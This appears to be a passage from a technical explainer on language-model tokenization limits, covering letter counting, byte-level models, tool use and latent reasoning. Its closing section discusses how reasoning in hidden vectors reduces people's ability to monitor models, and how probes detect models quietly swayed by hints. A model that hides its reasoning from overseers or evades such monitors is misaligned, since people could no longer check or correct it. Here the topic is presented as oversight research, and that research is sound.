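The best case for trusting some self-reports therefore comes from a model that nobody trained to report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, planted preferences through training instead of injecting a vector. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines according to five attributes, including noise and price. Each attribute has a random weight pᵢ, and the right choice is the machine with the higher total:

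U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minimumᵢ) / (maximumᵢ − minimumᵢ)

The training examples contained only choices and never stated the weights. In separate conversations, Atkinson and colleagues asked the model for the weights and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices. Because the weights were random, the model could not have guessed them from common sense.

| Training step | Correlation of choices with the true weights | Correlation of reported weights with choices |
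|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could accurately report how it was choosing. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to make the choices, but their reports never became accurate, and the 4B and 8B models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their actual choices.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that reports become accurate when the preferences are stored early enough for later layers to put them into words. The results for Qwen3-14B fit this account. Its reports were poor when they trained all 40 layers and much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

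They also measured how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting in 32 pairs of models with accurate and inaccurate reports. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate group, both tasks relied most on layer 38, whereas in the inaccurate group choosing relied most on layer 49. This is good evidence that the accurate reports and the choices share a cause.

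Such a report describes a lasting preference, which the model may have stored as a fact about Gregor Samsa, so it needn't involve observing anything at the time. The report may still be enough for someone who wants to know how the model will choose. The internal comparison is harder to apply elsewhere, because it requires prompts that bring out the behaviour the report is supposed to describe.

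## Methods that reduce these failures

A remedy has to address the cause of the failure. For example, showing a model the letters of a word can help it count them, but no change to the prompt can make it output a seahorse emoji, because Unicode does not include one.

### Spelling the word first

The cheapest remedy for miscounted letters is to have the model write out the word one letter at a time. If it writes the letters of "strawberry" as separate tokens and keeps a tally, the work looks like this:

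| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

At each letter, the model compares one token with "r" and adds one to its tally if they match. It can read the previous tally in its own text, so it doesn't have to do the whole count in one step. The model still has to spell the word correctly, which LLaMA3-8B usually did in Hiraoka and Inui's tests.

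Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, tested separate letters and written steps independently. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to count one letter in random strings of a's and b's, with 1,000 strings for each range of lengths. They used punctuation to change how the tokenizer split the strings, and in some tests they told the model to go through the string with a running counter. The model had no tools. These are the results for counting a's in strings of 20 to 30 letters:

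| Format of the string | Correct, immediate answer | Correct, with a running counter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Spaces between letters | 16.1% | 24.9% |
| Commas and spaces between letters | 19.4% | 38.6% |
| Each letter alone in its token | 15.8% | 81.6% |

Neither change was enough on its own. The counter lowered accuracy on plain strings of this length, though it helped with shorter ones. Spaces also separate the letters but raised accuracy to only 24.9 percent, so visible letters can't explain the whole gain. The tokenizer usually attaches a space to the letter next to it, and the model may have more trouble matching " a" with "a", or may lose track of its position more easily.

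A reasoning model can split a string into letters itself. Without being told to work in steps, OpenAI's o1 counted a letter correctly in 50 percent of plain strings of 30 to 40 letters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not make up for a poor tokenizer, since GPT-4o mini reached 56 to 71 percent at that length when each letter had its own token. But GPT-4o mini got less than 3 percent of plain strings right with a counter, so o1's reasoning may have made up for a good deal of the tokenizer's effect. In one wrong answer, o1 miscopied the string, listing 27 a's instead of 26, and then counted its list correctly.

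This method makes the answer longer. In counting a's in strings of 30 to 40 letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was most accurate with commas, at 91.4 percent, and slightly less accurate with each letter alone, at 87.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the second format led it to write too much irrelevant text. Splitting all input into letters made all three models in Yang and colleagues' study less accurate, so it would be a poor general policy. GlitchPatch avoids that problem for glitch tokens by changing only the tokens that fail.

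### Training on letter counts

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a particular task. If it works for letter counts, the model can answer without spelling anything out. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words and found that it got 15.25 percent wrong. They fine-tuned it on the right counts for another 7,790 words, and its error rate on the first set fell to 0.74 percent. They then did the same for a and m, and tested every model on all three letters:

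| Model | Errors on "r" | Errors on "a" | Errors on "m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Fine-tuned on "r" | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Fine-tuned on "a" | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Fine-tuned on "m" | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

The skill carried over very well to new words, but that is the less demanding test because new words share tokens with the training words. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's each token contains.

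Training on r nearly eliminated the errors on m, so the model must have learned something that isn't specific to r. It evidently already had much of the spelling information it needed, because no example told it which words contain an m. But training on r or m didn't help with a, and the study doesn't explain why. The model may also have learned only to check whether a word contains an m, which would produce few mistakes because few English words contain more than one.

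### Models that read bytes

Some models have a vocabulary of only the 256 possible bytes and a few special markers. In these models, "strawberry" is ten tokens, one for each letter. Long glitch tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" can't arise, because each token of text is a single byte. The drawback is that the model has to process about four times as many tokens for English text.

Many byte models save computation by grouping bytes into patches, which are usually about as long as ordinary tokens. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, describe a model they made by converting Olmo 3 7B, an open model with an ordinary tokenizer. Bolmo processes text as follows:

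1. It looks up a vector for each byte and adds Olmo's old embedding for the longest token that ends at that byte.
2. A small recurrent network adds information from earlier bytes.
3. A boundary predictor uses each byte and the one after it to decide whether a patch ends there.
4. The vector at the last byte of each patch enters the large transformer, which does most of the computation.
5. The model adds the transformer's latest output to the byte vectors, and a second small network predicts the next byte.

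When Bolmo generates text, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so the model predicts patch boundaries together with the bytes. The first step reuses Olmo's embedding table, so a glitch token's poor vector could in principle still reach the model.

Bolmo, which reads bytes, scored 78.6 percent on CUTE, a benchmark that includes spelling words and inserting, deleting and swapping letters. Olmo 3, which reads ordinary tokens, scored 56.9 percent. But Edman and Fraser (2026) point out in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* that Olmo 3 scored 72.9 percent after the same extra training as Bolmo, which included examples of CUTE-style tasks. About three quarters of Bolmo's gain therefore came from the extra training, and the rest from reading bytes.

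After the conversion, Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3, and its average score in mathematics is 48.9 percent, down from 55.3. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the loss in ability to the continued training rather than to the use of bytes. Longer patches make Bolmo faster, and it overtakes Olmo 3 in speed at about 6.6 bytes per patch.

Edman and Fraser suspected that the patches themselves weaken a model's grasp of letters. They trained small models from scratch on ordinary text, and then on CUTE tasks alone or on text that contained 1 percent CUTE tasks. Their patches were whole words. These are the CUTE scores and speeds of four models with 24 layers:

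| Model | CUTE tasks alone | 1% CUTE tasks | Training speed | Writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in every layer | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Byte and word layers interleaved | 91.8% | 44.3% | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Word layers early, most byte layers late | 92.0% | 17.8% | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Ordinary tokens | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.21 | 3.62 |

The third design is the closest to Bolmo. It learned letter tasks well when it trained on nothing else, but when they made up only 1 percent of the data, it did worse than the model with ordinary tokens. Word-level attention seems to be the main reason. A 12-layer model with ten word-level layers scored 0 percent on CUTE tasks, even when it trained on nothing else. When attention in those ten layers worked on bytes, the score rose to 64 percent, while the same change to the feed-forward networks raised it to only 1.4 percent.

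Pure byte models also do well at a larger scale. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on data that included CUTE-style tasks. The largest byte model scored 99.93 percent on CUTE, compared with 80.83 percent for its counterpart with ordinary tokens. On swapping letters within a word, the byte model scored 100 percent and the ordinary model 18 percent. But the ordinary model swapped letters correctly in 89.5 percent of random strings, which tokenizers tend to cut into shorter pieces. This is strong evidence that long tokens cause much of the difficulty with this task.

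The byte models predicted text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but worse than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Some of the extra work of writing bytes may be avoidable, because most bytes are easy to predict. In a simulation, a small model proposed the next bytes and a large one checked them all at once. The large model accepted about 9.5 bytes per check, almost exactly as much text as in the same test with ordinary tokens.

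Giving a model access to letters does not by itself teach it to manipulate them. *From Bytes to Ideas*, a 2025 paper on another byte model, reports that the model scored 97.3 percent on spelling but 1.9 percent on swapping letters. A comparable model with ordinary tokens scored 91.5 and 1.6 percent.

Using bytes instead of tokens would not correct a model's false belief that a seahorse emoji exists, either. A model learns what Unicode contains from its training text, and the choice of tokenizer doesn't change the content of that text. A byte model that tried to write the emoji would also fail as an ordinary model does, because no byte sequence encodes it.

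### Checking with a program or a list

A chatbot that can run code can count letters by writing a short program such as "strawberry".count("r"), running it, and copying the result. This works because the tokenizer converts the model's tokens back into text before the program runs, so the program receives the word's ten letters, which the model did not receive as input. Conde and colleagues note that an ordinary program counts letters far more efficiently than a language model, but they did not measure how much a chatbot improves when it can use one.

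For the seahorse emoji, the equivalent tool is a search of Unicode's emoji list. If the search returns nothing, the model has evidence that the emoji doesn't exist before it answers "Yes" or writes a fish. Unlike a byte vocabulary, the search can therefore correct the model's false belief, at least for that conversation.

A tool helps only if the model uses it, and a model that is confidently wrong may not. The small models in Choo and colleagues' study often misjudged what a request needed. The model also has to pass the right text to the tool. If it misreads " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", the program will correctly count the letters of "distribute". A system can avoid this by giving the program the user's original text. Each call also takes time, and the developer must provide a safe place to run the code.

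### Reasoning in vectors

A model can also reason step by step without writing anything. Coconut, a method of latent reasoning, feeds the last hidden state h straight back into the model instead of turning it into a token first:

written reasoning: next input = embedding of the token chosen from h

latent reasoning: next input = h

The model repeats the second step a set number of times and then writes its answer in ordinary tokens. *The Weight of Silence*, a 2026 paper on latent reasoning in chess, explains that this is attractive because a vector doesn't have to match a single vocabulary entry, so it could in principle hold several possible next steps at once. The method also uses less computation, because a few vectors can replace many tokens, and Yu and colleagues argue that most tokens in written reasoning only keep the text coherent.

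Latent reasoning removes the loss of information between steps, but the input and the final answer still consist of tokens, so it wouldn't reveal the letters in "berry" or supply a missing emoji. It also leaves out the written letters that make spelling out a word so effective.

So far, the gains are mixed. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. CODI and SIM-CoT are two methods that train a model to replace written steps with vectors:

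| Reasoning | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Written steps | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Vectors, CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Vectors, SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |

In mathematics, the vectors provided most of the benefit of written steps. On the common-sense questions, they worked better than written steps, but answering immediately worked better than both, so that result is not evidence that vectors are better for reasoning.

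Whether a model uses its latent steps depends on the task. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models with Coconut and then removed the latent steps. Accuracy fell from 35.7 to 7.7 percent in arithmetic but barely changed, from 98.0 to 97.8 percent, on a task that required following links in a graph. Part of the drop in arithmetic may come from the unfamiliar format, since a variant trained on a mix of stages from Coconut's curriculum improved from 30.8 to 39.1 percent without the latent steps.

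The main drawback is that people can no longer read the steps. The logit lens sometimes shows correct intermediate results in the vectors, but Aswal and colleagues found such results even more often in a control model that used fixed placeholder tokens and never fed its hidden states back. The control also reproduced a pattern on the graph task that earlier researchers had interpreted as a search through several paths. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, another 2026 paper, describes the vectors more optimistically, as meaningful steps that researchers can steer. Steering a vector shows that it affects the answer, but the controls show that researchers using a lens can easily misinterpret what the vector does.

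Written reasoning is an incomplete record too. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, also from 2026, argues that models can reason internally even when the visible tokens are meaningless and the same for every question. The practical question is how much oversight people lose when models stop writing out their reasoning.

Ferreira and colleagues tested this with hints. They added a sentence in which the user suggests the right answer, and recorded whether the hint changed the model's answer. Then they tried to detect the cases where it had changed, without seeing the model's answer to the question without the hint. A probe on the hidden states at the answer was the most consistent detector, whether the model had reasoned in words or in vectors.

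In mathematics, written steps could be as useful as the probe, because a model that relied on the hint often wrote steps that didn't lead to its answer. They were less useful for the common-sense questions, where many explanations fit the same answer. A detector trained on text decoded from the latent steps also matched the probe in mathematics but not on the common-sense questions.

These were very small models trained to exploit hints, so the results may not hold for larger ones. The probe also needed labelled examples and access to the hidden states. The developer of a closed model can have both, but a user who could once read the model's written steps has neither.
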